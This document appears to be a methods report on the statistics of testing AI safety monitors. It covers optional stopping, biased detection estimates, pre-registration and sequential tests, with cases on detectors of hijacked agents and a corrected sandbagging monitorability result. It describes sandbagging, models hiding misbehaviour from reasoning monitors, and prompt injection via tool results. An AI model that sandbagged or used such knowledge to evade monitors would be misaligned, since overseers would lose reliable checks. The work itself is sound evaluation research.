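If a carefully planned experiment gives a p-value slightly above 5%, Ludbrook considers it reasonable to use the results to calculate a larger sample size, collect the extra data and test again. He also reports an argument that the second test then needs no adjustment. That argument is hard to accept, because the experimenter would have stopped if the first test had been significant. The experimenter therefore has two chances to get a significant result, and with two equal batches the error rate is 8%, whatever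 the reason for continuing.

### Why endless looking always succeeds

*Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on comparing versions of a website, points out that an evaluator who keeps testing until a p-value drops below a fixed level, however long that takes, is certain to find an effect even when there is none.

To see why, let Sₙ be the total of the first n results, each measured as its difference from the value expected if there is nothing to find. Let σ be the standard deviation of one result. A 5% test is significant when Sₙ is further from zero than

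$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{n}$$

By a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest swings in Sₙ keep coming back to a size of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2n\ln\ln n}$$

Dividing the limit and the total's swings by σ√n gives a fixed limit of 1.96 and swings of √(2 ln ln n), which grow without bound. The total must therefore eventually cross this limit, or any stricter fixed limit.

There is also a less formal argument. If an evaluator looks at the results only after 100 runs, 1,000 runs, 10,000 runs and so on, 90% of the data are new at each look, so each look adds an almost fresh 5% chance of a false finding. With unlimited looks, a false finding is certain. But each look requires ten times as many runs as the one before, so the error rate in the table climbs slowly after the first few looks. The quantity √(2 ln ln n) passes 1.96 at around 900 runs and is still only 2.3 at a million.

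False findings also get smaller as the test goes on. If a monitor's true detection rate is 80%, a significant deviation is at least 11 percentage points at 50 runs but can be as small as 0.8 points at 10,000. Early false findings are therefore more damaging, and they also take fewer runs to produce.

### Biased estimates

Optional stopping also distorts the reported detection rate, even if the evaluator never calculates a p-value. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of misbehaving runs. The evaluator tests it on 20 runs and stops if it catches at least 18. Otherwise, the evaluator adds 20 more runs and reports the rate for all 40.

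The binomial distribution gives the probability of an early stop:

$$\Pr(X \ge 18) = \underbrace{0.1369}_{18\text{ caught}} + \underbrace{0.0576}_{19\text{ caught}} + \underbrace{0.0115}_{20\text{ caught}} \approx 0.206$$

About 21% of such tests therefore stop early. The average number caught in these tests is

$$\frac{18(0.1369) + 19(0.0576) + 20(0.0115)}{0.206} \approx 18.4$$

which is 92% of 20 runs.

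Over all tests, the monitor catches an average of 16 of the first 20 runs. Since the tests that stop early average 18.4, the others must average 15.4. Their second batch is an ordinary sample and averages 16. These longer tests therefore catch 31.4 of 40 runs on average and report 78.4%. The average over all tests is

$$0.206 \times 92.0\% + 0.794 \times 78.4\% \approx 81.2\%$$

The bias arises because good luck in the first batch counts in full, while bad luck is diluted by 20 further runs. It disappears if someone pools many of these tests by dividing total catches by total runs, since 40-run tests then count twice as much as 20-run tests. This only works if every test is available. If evaluators publish the early successes and keep working on the rest, readers will see an average of 92%.

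A bias of 1.2 points is small compared with the random error in a test of 20 or 40 runs. The danger is greater for someone who reads a single report of 18 catches in 20 and takes 90% as the monitor's true catch rate. The exact 95% interval for that result is 68% to 99%, so a reader who looks at it is much less likely to be misled.

The bias is worse when runs of the same task tend to give similar results. If the first 20 runs come from only two tasks, with the within-task correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the standard error of the first batch nearly doubles, from 9 points to 17. Very good early results then become more common and more extreme. Putting the runs in random order helps, because the first batch will then usually cover more tasks.

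### Which way each habit pushes the result

Ending a test when the monitor reaches a target makes the monitor look better than it is. Rerunning poor batches does the same, and the bias is larger if the evaluator discards the original results. Suppose an evaluator tests a monitor with a true detection rate of 80% on a batch of 50 runs, and repeats the batch once if the monitor scores below 80%. This happens 42% of the time. Reporting only the repeat in those cases gives an average detection rate of 82.2%, while combining it with the original batch gives 81.1%.

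Rerunning a batch is sometimes justified, for example when a tool stopped working. But if the evaluator looks for broken tools only after poor results, batches in which a fault raised the score will stay in the data. The evaluator has to check every batch, preferably before anyone sees the monitor's score.

The opposite habit makes a monitor look worse. Suppose an evaluator who is trying to show that a monitor is unreliable stops at the third miss. If N is the number of runs this takes, the reported miss rate is 3/N. With a true miss rate of 20%, its average is

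$$\sum_{n=3}^{\infty} \frac{3}{n}\binom{n-1}{2}(0.2)^3(0.8)^{n-3} \approx 26.3\%$$

The monitor therefore appears to catch about 74% of misbehaving runs instead of 80%. Stopping at the first miss would be much worse, giving an average of 60%. With three misses, leaving out the last run, which is a miss by design, corrects the bias. The estimated miss rate is then 2/(N − 1), which averages exactly 20%.

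The same bias affects false alarms, but in reverse, because a false alarm counts against the monitor. An evaluator who stops collecting benign runs while there are still no false alarms makes the monitor look better, and one who stops at the first false alarm makes it look worse.

When two monitors are compared, the stopping rule can favour one of them, depending on which results end the test. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that stopping at any significant result, whether it supports or contradicts the hypothesis, does not bias the conclusion about the direction of the effect. An evaluator who stops as soon as either monitor is significantly ahead does not favour one of two equally good monitors, but will still report a difference too often. A developer who keeps adding runs until the new monitor is ahead favours the new one.

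Early stopping also exaggerates real differences. If two monitors are tested on separate sets of 50 misbehaving runs and each detects around 80%, a difference has to be about 16 percentage points to be significant. With 500 runs each, 5 points is enough. If the true difference is 5 points and the evaluator stops at the first significant result, after 50 runs each, the published difference will be at least three times the true one.

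### When the search for failures goes quiet

Stopping a test because no failures have turned up for a while makes the monitor look better than it is. If an evaluator plans exactly 30 misbehaving runs and the monitor catches them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 9.5%. But if the evaluator keeps testing until the monitor catches 30 in a row, even a monitor that misses 10% of runs will eventually pass. On average, this takes about 226 runs and includes more than 20 misses, so a report that mentions only the last 30 runs is badly misleading.

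Reporting all 226 runs largely solves that problem, but rare failures may still go unseen. A monitor that misses 1% of runs has a 74% chance of no misses in its first 30. Pilditch (2026) warns in *Knowing When to Stop* that any test stopped early may end before rare but important events appear.

Red teams face a further difficulty because they choose each attempt based on earlier results. If they find no failures for a week, the monitor may have few weaknesses, or the team may have run out of ideas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that failing to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, and that the number of attack rounds can affect what a red team finds. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that passing a targeted set of tests does not prove that a system is robust, although finding a failure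 mode proves that it is not.

### Evidence that evaluators do this

There seems to be no published case or survey of optional stopping in tests of monitors, and there is little evidence about it in AI evaluation generally. Zhou and colleagues report that practitioners often assemble only 10 to 50 test cases and decide during collection what to test next and when to stop. They base this on practical guides to evaluation, which show what people recommend but not how often published results depend on optional stopping.

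Reporting standards are too weak to show readers when testing stopped on a good result. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, audited around 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. The audit focuses on what published documents normally contain and leaves decisions such as the testing protocol to pre-registration systems, so it cannot show how many evaluators stopped because they liked their results. A reader who doesn't know how many times the evaluators checked their results during testing cannot work out the true error rate.

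*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) simulated what would happen if a researcher trained a model ten times with different random seeds and reported the best three runs. The paper states explicitly that this is not an accusation against anyone. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a related problem in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. When language models searched another model for patterns of behaviour without statistical safeguards, between 40% and 95% of the patterns they reported were false. These errors came from testing many hypotheses, not from stopping on a good result.

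The practice is better documented in other fields. Ludbrook writes that laboratory researchers usually analyse accumulating data in secret and without adjustment, and that they are surprised when he objects. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) describes linguists who run an experiment until the result is significant. Its simulation of this practice gives an error rate of about 15%. Both accounts rest on the writers' own experience, but *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, in which 67% admitted to selective reporting. The paper suggests that a similar survey of machine-learning researchers would be easy to conduct.

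*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a study of monitors that decide when to restart a coding agent, took the precaution of fixing the stopping rule for each experiment before seeing any new outcomes. Each experiment was still a response to the one before, and the paper acknowledges that the series is not equivalent to a single pre-registered study.

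## Fixed-size tests and pre-registration

An evaluator can guard against stopping a test on a good result by setting the number of runs or recording the plan in advance. A test can have either precaution without the other, though people often treat them as one.

In a fixed-size test, the evaluator sets the number of runs before starting and does not change it in response to the results. Pre-registration means writing a dated record of the design and planned analysis before seeing any results, then publishing it or giving it to someone else to keep. The table gives a monitor test for each combination of the two.

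| Number of runs | Plan | Monitor test | What a reader can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Registered | A dated document sets 135 misbehaving runs and a pass mark of 116 flags | The stated error rates, which anyone can check against the plan |
| Fixed | Not registered | The evaluator has the same two numbers in mind and keeps to them | The same error rates, but only on the evaluator's word |
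| Depends on results | Registered | A dated document ends the test at the fifth miss or at 500 misbehaving runs, whichever comes first | Estimates and error rates calculated for that rule |
| Depends on results | Not registered | The evaluator adds batches of 20 runs until the detection rate looks good enough | Very little |

Registering a bad stopping rule does not lower its error rate, but it lets readers calculate that rate and discount the result. For example, the evaluator in the previous section who looked every ten runs and stopped at a detection rate of 90% would still have passed an 80% monitor 43% of the time if the rule had been registered.

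Fixed-size tests without registration are common because evaluators can't choose the size of a published benchmark, but they still have many other choices to make. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, scored recorded runs in which attackers had planted instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. They wrote internal plans for the detectors they trained themselves but registered none of them, and they last revised one plan after seeing the results it covered. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that prompts a language model to judge each action, and registered a plan for that test before the monitor had scored anything. Readers can therefore trust their predictions about AlignmentCheck more than those about the other detectors.

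### The size of a fixed test

The 50-run test in the first section failed a monitor with a true detection rate of 90% in 38% of cases, because 50 runs are too few to tell 90% from 80%. To find a better number, the evaluator has to state a detection rate p₀ that should not pass, a higher rate p₁ that should, and the tolerable probabilities α and β of a type I and a type II error. The number of misbehaving runs is then about

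$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

Here z_α is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share α in one tail of the bell curve, which is 1.645 for 5%. The pass mark must be z_α standard errors above p₀, so that a bad monitor rarely reaches it, and z_β standard errors below p₁, so that a good one rarely falls short. The formula gives the number of runs at which these two distances add up to the gap between p₀ and p₁. The test is one-sided because only a rate above p₀ counts in the monitor's favour.

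To tell 90% from 80% with a 5% error on each side, the evaluator needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.4 + 1.645 \times 0.3}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 133$$

The normal approximation is slightly inaccurate here. With 133 runs and a pass mark of 114, the exact binomial error rates are 5.8% and 4.2%. Using 135 runs and a pass mark of 116 brings both below 5%, to 4.9% and 4.8%.

| Should not pass | Should pass | Misbehaving runs (5% error on each side) |
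|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 46 |
| 80% | 90% | 133 |
| 90% | 95% | 291 |
| 80% | 85% | 621 |

The gap between the two rates has the largest effect on the number of runs needed. A wider gap requires fewer runs, but an evaluator who plans for 95% against 80% and collects 46 runs will fail a 90% monitor about half the time. A more honest way to reduce the number of runs is to accept a type II error of 20% instead of 5%, which lowers it from 133 to 83. All these numbers assume independent runs. With ten runs per task and the within-task correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the test needs about 490 runs instead of 133.

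### Counting all runs or only the misbehaving ones

If an agent misbehaves unprompted in 2% of its runs, an evaluator needs about 5,000 runs to collect 100 in which it misbehaves. If the evaluator fixes the total at 5,000, the number of misbehaving runs will usually be between 80 and 120, so the precision of the result isn't known in advance. The evaluator can instead continue until the hundredth misbehaving run. This fixes the precision, but the total will usually be between 4,000 and 6,000 runs, which makes the test harder to budget for.

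Both designs are valid as long as the test's stopping point depends only on the labels, not on the monitor's flags. This condition fails if the evaluator finds misbehaviour by reading the runs that the monitor flagged. Each detection then brings the end of the test closer, while most misses are never counted.

Transcripts built to contain harmful actions avoid the problem because a company can make exactly 135 of them, though they may not resemble what its agents would really do. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic use such transcripts to test their offline monitors, which review actions after the agent has taken them.

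An archive of old runs can also be too small for the planned sample. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of an agent benchmark, planned to recheck the labels of 200 archived episodes classed as collapsed. The archive contained only 106 such episodes, so the study used them all and reported the deviation from its plan. In a monitor test with a measured detection rate of 80%, the same shortfall would widen the 95% confidence interval from ±5.5 to ±7.6 percentage points.

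### Stopping at a set number of misses

Choosing a sensible fixed sample size is hard without some idea of the miss rate. At a miss rate of 10%, 50 misbehaving runs contain about five misses, but at 1% they usually contain none. An evaluator can instead keep testing until the monitor has missed a fixed number of misbehaving runs. Reaching five misses takes about 50 misbehaving runs at a miss rate of 10% and about 500 at 1%.

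Dividing k by the number of runs n would overstate the miss rate, as in the previous section's example with three misses. J. B. S. Haldane published the general correction in 1945:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

If the fifth miss comes at run 60, the estimate is 4/59, or 6.8%, and not 5/60, or 8.3%.

To see why this is unbiased, multiply each possible estimate by the probability that the k-th miss comes at run n, and add up the results. With a true miss rate of q,

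$$\sum_{n \ge k} \frac{k-1}{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k-1}q^k(1-q)^{n-k} = q\sum_{n \ge k}\binom{n-2}{k-2}q^{k-1}(1-q)^{n-k} = q$$

Each term in the second sum is the probability that miss number k − 1 comes at run n − 1. That miss has to come at some run, so the terms add up to 1.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If the fifth miss occurs on run 60, the exact 95% interval for the miss rate is about 3% to 16%.

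The number of runs needed also has no upper limit. If the monitor misses only one misbehaving run in a thousand, it takes about 5,000 such runs to see five misses. The plan therefore needs a cap, such as 500 runs. If the test reaches the cap first, the evaluator reports the ordinary share of misses, and the combined procedure is still unbiased. However, the evaluator must choose k and the cap before the test starts. Someone who stops after a third miss because the monitor looks bad enough can claim to have planned on three, and readers cannot check this without a registered plan.

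### What a registration has to fix

Researchers can bias a test towards the result they prefer through other choices besides the number of runs, so a registration for a monitor test should fix at least the following.

| Item | Example entry | Choice it closes off |
|---|---|---|
| Run horizon | Every run continues for 60 steps after onset | Ending runs at the length that suits the monitor |
| Labels | A script checks whether the file left the server, and failed attempts form a separate group | Deciding whether attempts count after seeing which ones the monitor flagged |
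| Threshold procedure | The fifth-highest maximum from 200 benign runs kept out of the test | Choosing the threshold that works best on the test runs |
| Exclusions | Only runs in which a tool crashed, after a check of every batch before scoring | Dropping or repeating poor batches |
| Monitor errors | A refusal or unreadable output counts as no alarm | Treating errors in whichever way improves the score |
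| Main measure | Detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate | Reporting whichever measure came out best |
| Size or stopping rule | 135 misbehaving runs with a pass mark of 116 | Stopping on a good result |

The entry for monitor errors is easy to forget. When Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model refused 174 times on their main set of recorded runs. They counted each refusal as a flag, which is the released monitor's default, and the false-alarm rate was 3.8%. Without the refusals it would have been 2.8%. Either figure is defensible, so the evaluator should choose how to count refusals before seeing the results.

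A pre-registration needs to name the main measure and state the criterion for judging it. Abbasi and colleagues predicted that AlignmentCheck would be unusable if 2% of sessions were attacks, which they defined as the upper end of the interval for the share of alarms that were genuine falling below 50%. With Llama 3.3 as the underlying model, the share was 9.6% and the prediction held. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share was 32%, but the interval reached 59%, so the result did not meet the criterion. Without a registered criterion, they could easily have presented the 32% as a second confirmation.

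*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that adds the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the limits on retries and the history of pilot testing. The pilot history matters because a monitor's prompt is usually chosen after many trials. If an evaluator tried fifteen prompts on the same 50 runs and kept the best, its score is partly luck, and the evaluator needs new runs to test the monitor.

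### The case against registration

Few evaluators pre-register their tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (March 2026) called pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". There are some reasonable objections to the practice.

Vaccaro argues that pre-registration matters even when AI experiments are cheap, because low cost makes it easier to keep trying variations until one works. This is a reply to an economics paper that doubts the benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. To illustrate the problem, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull a later estimate towards it. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The simulation shows how much researchers can change a result by choosing a different version, but not how often they do so. In monitor tests,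 trying variations is easiest in replay, because scoring 200 old transcripts with another prompt costs very little, while running 200 new agents is expensive.

Publishing the code lets others rerun the final version of a test, but they can't see the versions that the evaluator abandoned, so it does not fully replace pre-registration.

Researchers can also cheat by running the whole test before registering it. Vaccaro's template asks them to confirm that they have not begun collecting data, but Vaccaro concedes that they can lie. For a monitor test, having a third party generate or hold the misbehaving runs would be a stronger safeguard than a signed statement.

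The most serious objection to pre-registration is that it is rigid, particularly in a new environment. In their checklist, Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators to make a verifiable plan before building the evaluation. But an evaluator can't choose a sensible run horizon without knowing roughly when the agents start to misbehave. It is more practical to run a pilot, register the plan and then leave the pilot runs out of the final count.

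Pre-registering a test doesn't guarantee that it will produce enough cases to analyse. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied whether the built-in checks in programs written by AI agents detected failures caused by a change in the environment. These checks look for failed tasks rather than misbehaviour, but the problem is the same. In one environment, a set of simulated apps called AppWorld, both of the registered definitions of failure produced too few failures to analyse. Cao and colleagues wrote a new definition after seeing those results, and found that the checks missed 89% of 28 failures.

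That figure alone would deserve some suspicion, so Cao and colleagues registered the new definition and repeated the test with 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95% of 112 failures. Reporting a changed analysis as exploratory and then confirming it on new data is the best response to an unforeseen fault. The study also lists the outcomes of all 120 of its registered predictions, of which 69 held, 36 failed and most of the rest were undetermined. A reader who saw only the successes would overestimate how well the researchers understood these checks.

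Another option is to amend the plan and date the change. Abbasi and colleagues had predicted that AlignmentCheck would flag fewer unsuccessful attacks than a simple text classifier, but the classifier flagged none, so no monitor could have flagged fewer. They added a comparison with a different classifier and recorded the amendment before analysing any of AlignmentCheck's results. They still reported the original prediction as impossible to meet.

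The date of an amendment matters because some amendments are responses to failure. The registration for *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of when agents stop calling tools, was a single document that the researchers could add to but not edit. They added one amendment after a registered test had failed. The amendment was legitimate because it preceded the runs it governed, but readers can see what prompted it and treat the new test with more caution.

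Vaccaro's template allows for staged designs, in which the evaluator plans for changes by registering a rule for what to do after the pilot. For example, a monitor test might double its run horizon if fewer than five of 100 pilot runs misbehave. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* had such a rule for an experiment meant to include an agent from another company. None of that agent's 120 pilot episodes collapsed, so the researchers dropped the agent. This avoided many uninformative runs, but left open whether the findings applied to other companies' models.

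### A false drop in monitorability

In April 2026, OpenAI corrected an error that had made one of its models appear to become harder to monitor during training. Guan and colleagues explain the correction alongside their code. The error came from a rule about which problems to include, and a pre-registration would normally contain that kind of rule.

The rule applies to the tests, mentioned earlier, in which OpenAI runs each problem with and without a change meant to induce a behaviour, such as a hint in the prompt. The model answers 30 times each way. If the behaviour occurs in a share p₀ of the group without the change and p₁ of the group with it, the estimated effect is

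$$\widehat{TE} = \hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_0$$

The monitor has to detect this effect from the model's reasoning. OpenAI kept every problem with an estimated effect above zero and excluded the rest.

In the earlier example with five runs of each kind, 34% of problems with no real effect passed this filter by chance. With 30 samples in each group, over 40% pass, because exact ties are rarer.

The damage showed up in the test for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than one can. At later steps of a long reinforcement-learning run, the average effect among the included problems fell towards zero. The monitorability score (g-mean squared) fell too, which made it look as though the model was still sandbagging but had stopped revealing it in its reasoning. When Guan and colleagues read samples from those steps, they found many wrong answers on problems with little effect. These often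 weren't the wrong answer that the hint had suggested, and were mostly ordinary mistakes.

An invented example shows how this lowers the measured detection rate. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of real effects and raises an alarm on 10% of the problems that only appear to have one. The filter keeps every problem with a real effect and 40% of the rest. Early in training, 60 of 100 problems have a real effect, so the filter keeps those 60 and 16 others, and the measured detection rate is 73%. Later, only 10 of 100 have a real effect, so the filter keeps those 10 and 36 others, and the measured rate falls to 27% even though the monitor still detects 90% of real effects.

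### Selecting on one part and estimating on the other

An obvious remedy is to keep only problems whose effect is large compared with its standard error:

$$\widehat{TE} > 1.96 \times \widehat{SE}(\widehat{TE})$$

This removes most of the noise but introduces a bias similar to that of optional stopping. A problem with a small real effect passes only if chance makes the effect look large, and the score then includes those same samples. Guan and colleagues call such problems "p-hacked" survivors.

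They therefore split the samples for each problem at random. They use 60% (18 in each group) to decide whether the problem passes the stricter filter, and the other 40% (12 in each group) to calculate its score. A lucky result in the selection samples doesn't change the estimation samples. They still require a positive effect in the estimation samples, which leaves a small amount of selection on the same data. But for a behaviour with a 20% base rate, only about 1% of problems with no real effect would meet both conditions.

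The filter also rejects many real effects. If the change raises the frequency of a behaviour from 20% to 40%, the problem has roughly a 30% chance of passing the filter on 18 samples per group, compared with about 40% if all 30 were available for selection.

OpenAI also withholds the score when fewer than 10% of the problems qualify. This rule was already in force when the false drop appeared, but it had no effect because so many noisy problems qualified. With the new filter, the share of qualifying problems fell below 10% from about step 600 of the training run, so OpenAI no longer reports a score for those steps and the apparent drop no longer appears in the results.

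That is not evidence that monitorability stayed high, because the corrected analysis shows that the test had too little sandbagging left after step 600 to measure it. The few remaining cases could have been easier or harder to detect than the earlier ones. The 10% limit is also a convention. Xiong and colleagues use the same measure with a 5% limit, and a lower limit can keep a score that a higher one would remove.

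### Whether registration would have prevented the error

Registration alone would probably not have prevented the false drop. The original filter was a fixed rule with a sensible purpose, and OpenAI did not choose it after seeing the scores to get a result it liked. OpenAI could have registered the rule word for word and still obtained the same result. A simulation would have been more useful. Guan and colleagues later generated data with 30 samples per group and no real effects, and found that the old filter kept about half the problems. Anyone could have run that simulation before the first test, and a registration could require one for every filter.

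Registration would have helped readers to judge the correction. OpenAI saw an unwelcome result, changed the analysis, and the result went away, which is the pattern that registration is meant to expose. There are good reasons to accept this change. The flaw shows up in simulated data where the truth is known, the samples that Guan and colleagues read are consistent with it, and OpenAI has applied the new filter to several other models and released the code. The 10% limit was also set before the problem appeared, but the 60/40 split and the cut-off of 1.96 were chosen afterwards. If OpenAI now registers both and applies them unchanged to the next training run, readers won't have to rely on its reasons for choosing them.

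## Sequential tests that control the error rate

A monitor that flags all of the first 40 misbehaving runs in a test very probably catches more than 80% of such runs overall. A monitor with a true rate of exactly 80% would do this in only about one test in 7,500. An evaluator committed to a fixed-size test of 135 runs would still have to collect the other 95. A sequential test lets the evaluator stop early while keeping the error rate at a stated level. In exchange, the evaluator accepts an unpredictable test length, a stricter cut-off or a wider interval.

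### Wald's test

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. The evaluator chooses a detection rate at which a monitor should fail, here 80%, and one at which it should pass, here 90%. After each misbehaving run, the evaluator calculates the ratio of the probability of the results so far at a 90% detection rate to their probability at 80%.

A catch is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as probable at the higher rate, and a miss is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 times as probable. The ratios multiply from run to run, so their logarithms add up. After c catches and m misses, the log evidence is

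$$\Lambda = 0.118\,c - 0.693\,m$$

The monitor passes when Λ reaches 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94. These limits come from the tolerable error rates. Let A be the ratio at which the monitor passes. Every series of results that ends in a pass is then at least A times as probable at 90% as at 80%. Adding up all such series, a 90% monitor must be at least A times as likely to pass as an 80% monitor:

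$$1-\beta \ge A\,\alpha \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha \le \frac{1-\beta}{A}$$

With both errors at 5%, A is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and ln 19 is 2.94. The same argument for failures gives −2.94.

In practice, the evaluator only has to count misses.

| Misbehaving runs so far | Pass if misses are at most | Fail if misses are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 8 |
| 50 | 3 | 11 |
| 100 | 10 | 19 |
| 200 | 25 | 33 |

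The monitor from the first section flagged 46 of 50 runs. With four misses, it would not pass yet. It would need to flag three more runs in a row.

To find the average length of the test, divide the average log evidence at the end by the average change per run. For a monitor with a true rate of 90%, this gives

$$\frac{0.95 \times 2.94 - 0.05 \times 2.94}{0.9 \times 0.118 - 0.1 \times 0.693} \approx 72 \text{ runs}$$

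The same calculation gives 60 runs for a true rate of 80%, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 133. A complex run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15, according to *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing whether an agent has got worse. At that price, 61 fewer runs save roughly $300 to $900.

These averages are slightly too low because the formula assumes that Λ lands exactly on a limit. A single miss moves Λ by 0.693, so it usually overshoots the lower limit, and the true averages are a few runs higher. The error rates are approximate too. The limits guarantee only that each error rate is below 5.3% and that their sum is at most 10%.

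Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average at either of the two named catch rates. Their proof doesn't cover the rates in between. At a true catch rate of 85.5%, the effects of catches and misses on Λ cancel out on average, so Λ reaches a limit only by chance. The test then takes about 115 runs on average and passes the monitor about half the time. Roughly 30% of such tests are unfinished after 135 runs, the length of the fixed-size test, and 15% are unfinished after 200.

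An evaluator with a limited budget therefore needs to cap the sample size. If the test reaches the cap without a decision, the safest verdict is "inconclusive", which Bhardwaj's framework uses alongside pass and fail. This verdict can't increase the probability of passing a bad monitor, though it leaves some good monitors without a pass.

The test ends very quickly when a monitor's true catch rate lies outside the two named rates. It takes about 27 runs on average for a monitor that catches 99%, and about 15 for one that catches 60%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make language-model evaluation more efficient, also notes that the savings of sequential methods depend on difficulty. Bhardwaj reports that Wald's test cut the number of trials by 78% in three agent scenarios, but those trials measured how often agents completed tasks and did not involve monitors. In the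 monitor example, a cut of that size would leave about 29 runs, the average for a monitor that catches 98%.

Wald's test saves the most runs when the rates being compared are low, as false-alarm rates are. A fixed-size test needs about 15,700 benign runs to tell a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, with 5% error rates. Wald's test needs about 8,600 on average if the true rate is 0.1% and 6,900 if it is 0.2%. A monitor can pass after as few as about 2,940 benign runs if none of them raises an alarm.

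### A few planned looks

Wald's test needs an updated count after every run, which is awkward if runs finish in batches or if people label the transcripts once a week. A group-sequential test uses a few planned looks at the data instead, with the cut-offs set to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

Stuart Pocock's 1977 design uses the same cut-off at every look. With four equally spaced looks, the cut-off is a p-value of 0.0182, which corresponds to a result 2.36 standard errors from the rate being tested. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 design starts with a very strict cut-off and relaxes it, so that the last look is almost an ordinary test. Its cut-offs for four looks are about 4.05, 2.86, 2.34 and 2.02 standard errors.

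The table applies both designs to a test of whether a monitor's detection rate differs from 80%, in which the evaluator checks the results after every 50 misbehaving runs. It gives the number of flags at which the evaluator can stop and conclude that the rate is above 80%.

| Misbehaving runs | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47 | Not possible |
| 100 | 90 | 92 |
| 150 | 132 | 132 |
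| 200 | 174 | 172 |

At the first look, the O'Brien–Fleming cut-off would require a detection rate of 103%, so no monitor can pass at that point. At the last look, the design requires 172 flags, the same number as a single test of 200 runs, so the three earlier looks barely raise the final cut-off. Under Pocock's design, they raise it by two flags.

For a monitor with a true rate of 90%, Pocock's test takes 115 runs on average and passes the monitor 94% of the time, while the O'Brien–Fleming test takes 142 runs on average and passes it 97% of the time. Pocock's test suits an evaluator who mainly wants to save runs. The O'Brien–Fleming test is better if wrongly failing a monitor would have serious consequences, or if the evaluator wants a reasonably large sample regardless of the result. To match a fixed-size test with 90% power, a four-look Pocock test needs a maximum sample about 18% larger,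 and an O'Brien–Fleming test needs one about 2% larger.

Both designs assume equally spaced looks, which are hard to arrange when misbehaviour is unprompted, because the number of misbehaving runs varies from batch to batch. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this in 1983 with error-spending functions. The evaluator decides beforehand how much of the 5% to use up by the time they have collected any given share of the planned sample, then calculates each cut-off when the look takes place.

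Suppose an evaluator plans to use 200 misbehaving runs and spends the 5% error rate evenly across them. If the first look comes at 40 runs, a fifth of the total, it can use a fifth of the 5%, so its cut-off is a p-value of 1%. If the second look comes at 110 runs, the two looks together can use 2.75%. The evaluator therefore sets the second cut-off so that the probability of a false finding at that look, but not at the first, is 1.75%. The other 2.25% is left for the end. The timing of looks can depend on the calendar or on how many labels are ready, but not on the monitor's flags. An evaluator who adds a look because the monitor is close to passing will raise the error rate.

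Arviv and colleagues applied a group-sequential test with a Pocock spending function to the recorded scores of 206 vision-language models on 31 benchmarks. Stopping each evaluation once the interval around a model's score had narrowed to plus or minus 2.5 points took 80% less data than running the full benchmarks. These scores measure capability, and the saving is relative to benchmarks that have far more items than most monitor tests have runs. A test limited to 200 misbehaving runs cannot reach a margin of 2.5 points. The method also assumes that items are independent and that the number of looks is set in advance.

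### Evidence that is valid at any time

The evaluator may not know in advance how many times they will check the results, or whether another team will continue the test later. E-values are designed for this situation. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true.

The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-value. The easiest way to see this is to treat it as a bet against the hypothesis that the monitor catches 80%. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1. Each catch multiplies the stake by 1.125, and each miss halves it. If the true rate is 80%, the average multiplier is

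$$0.8 \times 1.125 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1$$

so the bet is fair, and the stake doesn't grow on average. If the true rate is lower, the average multiplier is below 1, so the same bet also covers every rate under 80%. The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2020), in *Universal Inference*, prove that a likelihood ratio with an alternative chosen independently of the data being scored has an average of at most 1. Weighting each possible ratio by its probability under the hypothesis cancels the denominator and leaves only the probabilities under the alternative, which can't add up to more than 1.

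Let E_t be the stake after t runs. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a gambler in a fair game is unlikely ever to become rich:

$$\Pr\left(\text{there is some } t \text{ with } E_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

This is Ville's inequality. For α = 5%, the limit is 20. Suppose the evaluator plans to stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. If that happens with probability x, those cases alone contribute at least 20x to the average final stake. In a fair game, the average is at most 1, so x can't exceed 1/20.

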